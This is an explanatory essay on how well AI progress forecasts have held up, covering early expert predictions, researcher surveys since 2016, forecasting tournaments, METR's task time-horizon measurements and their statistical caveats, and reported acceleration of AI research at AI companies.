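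Kott and Perconti report a 0.4% probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap between information technology and the rest. Their calculation treats all 81 statements as independent, but many depended on the same advances in electronics, and 33 came at least partly from one author. The gap may well be real, especially since Albright found a similar one, but the evidence for it is weaker than the 0.4% figure suggests.

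The AI dates have the same problem. Muehlhauser sorted an edited list of 65 of them and found that 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who had met in the 1990s, many of them through the same mailing lists. Another 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and five from the earliest AI scientists. The people who assembled the collection were working with MIRI, which one of those futurists had co-founded. If they had started their search from another social circle, they might have found quite different dates.

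### Does past overpromising make today's forecasts too optimistic?

Muehlhauser began his review because he kept encountering the argument that researchers have repeatedly promised too much from AI, and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic as well. Many people find this argument convincing.

The failure of past AI forecasts is a good reason to doubt new ones, even those that look reasonable. By 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had counted 15 predictions whose dates had passed, and all of them had failed. AI forecasters still get little feedback, and many of them still benefit when people expect success soon. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that the field had found itself "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was scarce.

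That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because until a machine exists, every predicted date that has passed was too early. In 1902, everyone who had predicted a powered aeroplane by 1900 had been wrong, yet the Wright brothers flew the next year. Forecasts that are too late can't be proved wrong until the machine arrives. All the forecasts that can be checked before then will therefore have failed, whether the machine is close or far off.

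The machine's absence can prove several forecasts wrong at once, so 15 failed forecasts do not amount to 15 separate tests. If two people in 1960 predict the machine for 1975 and 1980, its absence in 1980 proves both wrong. A new test begins only when someone makes a new forecast after the old date has passed. Suppose that, starting in 1956, forecasters always gave the machine an even chance of arriving within twenty years. By 2016, three twenty-year periods would have passed without it, ending in 1976, 1996 and 2016. Even if the forecasters had judged the odds perfectly, this would happen one time in eight. Fifteen independent failures at the same odds would happen one time in 32,768. Three failures are a reason for suspicion, but they do not prove a lasting bias.

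The history is also less repetitive than the argument implies. Muehlhauser points out that the optimists did not persuade everyone, even at the height of the early hype. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said he would bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs answered that these were "nice bets" but asked how long he would have to wait.

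The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about selling knowledge-based systems for narrow jobs, not about human-level machines. Senior researchers tried to restrain it, and at a 1984 panel they introduced the term "AI winter" to warn of what would follow if expectations rose too high. Investors who lost money in the collapse that followed had good reason to distrust sales claims, but they had learned much less about predicting when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, since hardly anyone had published a date.

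Being sceptical of every forecast doesn't work well either. Wise found that predictions of change and of no change were equally accurate. If Fye and colleagues are right that predicted dates are too early about as often as too late, adding ten years to every date will improve some forecasts and worsen others.

Past failures are a better guide to a new forecast when it relies on the same reasoning as the forecasts that failed. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need only hard work and money from goals that need a new idea. People can estimate fairly well when they will reach the first kind, as engineers do with faster chips. Proving a famous conjecture is a goal of the second kind, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will do it. Anyone who uses computing power alone to predict when human-level machines will arrive assumes that no new idea is necessary. McCarthy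 raised this objection to Moravec in 1976.

A measurable goal also helps forecasters. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, consider most past AI forecasts ineffective but make an exception for one about chess. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. The prediction was only two years ahead, so it is weak evidence for long-range forecasting. Russell and Norvig also had thirty years of ratings to work from, whereas nobody has a comparable scale for general intelligence.

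Armstrong and Sotala recommended that forecasters be much less certain about any date, not that they simply choose later ones. Someone who expects human-level machine intelligence in 18 to 22 years might widen the range to between 5 and 60 years. The wider range allows for another disappointment like those of the 1960s, and also for an arrival earlier than originally forecast.

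## Have recent AI forecasts erred in the same way?

Experts in 1973 expected full versions of most of their imaginary products decades too early. Recent forecasters have made large errors in the opposite direction, especially about examinations and other tests a computer can take. They have also expected progress too soon in robotics and in AI as a whole. Some of their forecasts relied on expert judgement and others extended a measured trend, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the two methods.

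### What AI researchers have expected since 2016

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a higher standard than matching an ordinary adult. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey with a similar question, but machines only had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

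| Survey | Even chance of the machine by | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2058 | 42 years |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), is the source of the last two dates. The expected date hardly changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier within a single year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the change.

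Other answers suggest that these dates are not very solid. In 2023 the respondents' median date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, down from 2164 the year before. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 to the time it takes to put machines to work. But the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. Zhang and colleagues found another effect of wording. People who named a year for a given probability expected a wait 57% shorter than people who gave a probability for a given year.

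Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. As a group, these 49 had moved their date for machines that outdo workers at everything from 2062 to 2076, though a shift that large could be due to chance in such a small sample. Over the same three years, the date researchers gave for a machine that writes a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. Progress in language models evidently made them more hopeful about writing but not about everything else.

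### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when machines will reach human level, but some narrower questions have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. About half were subject experts, and the rest were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The table shows two questions from the tournament and two from the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

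| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad? | Experts: 2030; superforecasters: 2035 | July 2025 |
| How well will AI do by mid-2025 on MATH, a set of school competition problems? | Experts gave the actual result a 21% chance; superforecasters gave it 9% | Better than most expected |
| When will AI match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates? | AI researchers: about 2050 | 2025 |
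| When will a robot fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant? | AI researchers: about 2022 | Not by 2022 |

The Putnam date is based on a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The model used far more computing than an ordinary user would pay for, but the researchers' forecast was still about 25 years too late. They also expected the laundry robot too soon. They may have judged difficulty by what people find hard, which is a poor guide to what is hard for machines.

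The superforecasters put the chance of a gold-medal performance by the end of 2025 at only 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. Their Brier scores on this question were 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. But the three mathematics questions are so closely related that together they count as little more than one test. From 2024, companies trained language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching answers that a program can check, and this helped with all three.

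The institute has since surveyed experts regularly, and in 2026 it concluded from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Because that conclusion is based on tests, it doesn't show that the same experts are too pessimistic about when machines will do most jobs.

### Extending METR's trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's task time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a human two hours in a few minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

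METR times skilled people on most of the tasks and lets each AI system attempt every task several times. It then assumes that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

and finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the results. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The other number, *β*, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6, a system succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 71 minutes.

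In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, and 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. Suppose a forecaster used only these two estimates to predict the horizon of a leading model on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

The horizon grew by 154 minutes in the 164 days between the first two releases, or 0.94 minutes a day. A straight line adds another 171 minutes over the next 182 days. If the horizon instead grows by a constant percentage, it doubles every 89 days, so it should roughly quadruple over those 182 days. METR's measurement for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes.

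| Method | Horizon on 5 February 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | about 385 minutes | 46% too low |
| Constant doubling | about 880 minutes | 22% too high |
| Measured | 719 minutes | |

Constant doubling did better, but its accuracy depends on where the forecaster starts. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Extrapolating from GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to February 2026 gives 87 minutes with a straight line and about 240 minutes with constant doubling. The first is too low by a factor of eight and the second by a factor of three. Horizons doubled about every six months between those two models and about every three months afterwards. Exponential growth bias can't explain the second error, because the forecaster calculated the doubling correctly and the trend then got steeper.

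Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, predicted on 14 January that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added some to account for the recent speed-up. Within a month, Opus 4.6 had reached half the horizon she predicted. She then raised her estimate to more than 100 hours. METR may not have been able to test either forecast with the tasks it had, and from May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

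### How good are the measurements?

The wide margin of error in each horizon weakens the comparison between the two methods. METR's 95% intervals ran from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stays at 60 minutes, moving GPT-5's from the bottom of its interval to the top raises the constant-doubling forecast from 4 to 80 hours. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which includes both the straight-line and exponential forecasts.

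The three values also come from slightly different calculations. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the 60 and 214 minutes do not. If the correction lowered GPT-5's value by 10%, constant doubling would predict about 700 minutes instead of 880, close to the 719 that METR measured.

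Counting only METR's private tasks, which is also a reasonable choice, reverses the result. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. On the private tasks, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes (431 minutes), while the other models' horizons mostly change by 10% or less. The straight line would then be only slightly too low, and constant doubling would be too high by a factor of about two. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning problems at which Opus 4.6 was very good, and METR took this as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

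The formula can even give a model a shorter estimated horizon for doing better. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

The pace of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. METR uses the same tasks for every model, so if its estimates of human times are all too long, every horizon is too long in roughly the same proportion and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons themselves could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more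 skilled people, which is a possible source of bias.

A steady doubling time still doesn't mean each doubling is the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth after GPT-4 was easy by this measure, and the later growth is more impressive than it looks on the chart.

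*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) takes this objection further, arguing that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each additional unit means the same improvement, as each additional degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, "exponential" describes a particular measure rather than AI capability itself. This weakens any inference from the shape of the curve to when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. METR's forecasts still have some use, since people can check whether a system completes a 20-hour programming task.

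### An audit of the data

Fabricio Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but instead audited the data in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026). He collected public records on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. He wanted to relate the computing power used in training to the task time horizon, but only seven systems had a figure for both. Companies had not published enough to estimate the computing power used to train 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026. METR had not measured the time horizon of any of the 35 systems whose weights anyone can download.

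Changes in the tests were another problem. METR replaced its task collection in January 2026, and Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, though with only seven models the true value could be anywhere from just above 1 to about 1.4. Progress therefore looks faster on the new tasks, even though the models are the same. METR itself reported that its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 with the new version. A forecaster who joined old values to new ones without an adjustment could mistake part of the change for an acceleration.

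Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his collection came from METR's time horizon work. By a standard measure of concentration, this was equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. Any flaw in METR's tasks would therefore affect most of the evidence. Costa does not blame METR, whose openness about its own errors made much of the audit possible.

His sample leaves out some AI systems, and he chose it partly for the analysis he had hoped to do, so the percentages describe only that sample. The percentages also cover only public data. AI companies may have much better records, but outside forecasters can't use them.

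### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Unlike the surveys, it gave predictions for the next few months, so readers could check them almost at once.

By August 2025 the scenario was already predicting faster progress than had occurred. In a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter pointed out that it predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, by the end of that month. The actual top score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so AI had made about half the expected gain. Another commenter noted that the scenario projected AI would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes at that success rate.

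In February 2026 the authors graded their own predictions for 2025. They found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their other predictions were on schedule. This self-assessment is more credible than most because it is unfavourable. The writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at four hours, so the scenario's time-horizon forecast was only a few months early.

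Dates on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, have also moved later. Its users' median date for the first general AI system was 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 by July 2026. This may not be a mistake, because people who think such a system is equally likely to arrive in any year will move their median date a year later for every year that passes without it. Over a longer period, the dates moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on similar questions had shrunk from fifty years to five by 2025.

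### Will the curves steepen, hold or flatten?

The best evidence for a steeper curve comes from inside Anthropic, where METR's staff examined internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. With great uncertainty, they attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. They saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months.

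Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look like an acceleration. It adds that Anthropic's index covers only tasks that are easy to check.

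The report surprised some close observers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast would still be right if the true speed-up were at the bottom of METR's range. Several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, then moved their dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz welcomes the new dates but thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier. Because the forecasters were reacting to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

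Public data show a steadier pace. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI calculated that its models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own", 2026). That is 17% faster than Epoch's figure, far less than a doubling. Both findings could be correct, since they cover different companies and METR's includes models that Anthropic had not released.

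Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the charts are a poor guide to real work. He used figures from Google and OpenAI on their own researchers' tasks. AI completed 80% of tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of human time. METR uses times for people who are new to a problem, and a specialist who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected.

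OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sounds more hopeful. It reports that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. METR's formula helps reconcile this with Naam's argument. When fitted to those four percentages, it gives a horizon at 50% success that grew from about 50 minutes to about 130, doubling roughly every five months. The horizon at 80% success grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents got much better at long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. This calculation is rough, because the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data and researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work by October.

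The growth could also slow. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and companies can't keep increasing their spending on it faster than their other spending. METR has begun to test work that is harder to check. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, so forecasters don't yet have a trend to extend for this ability.
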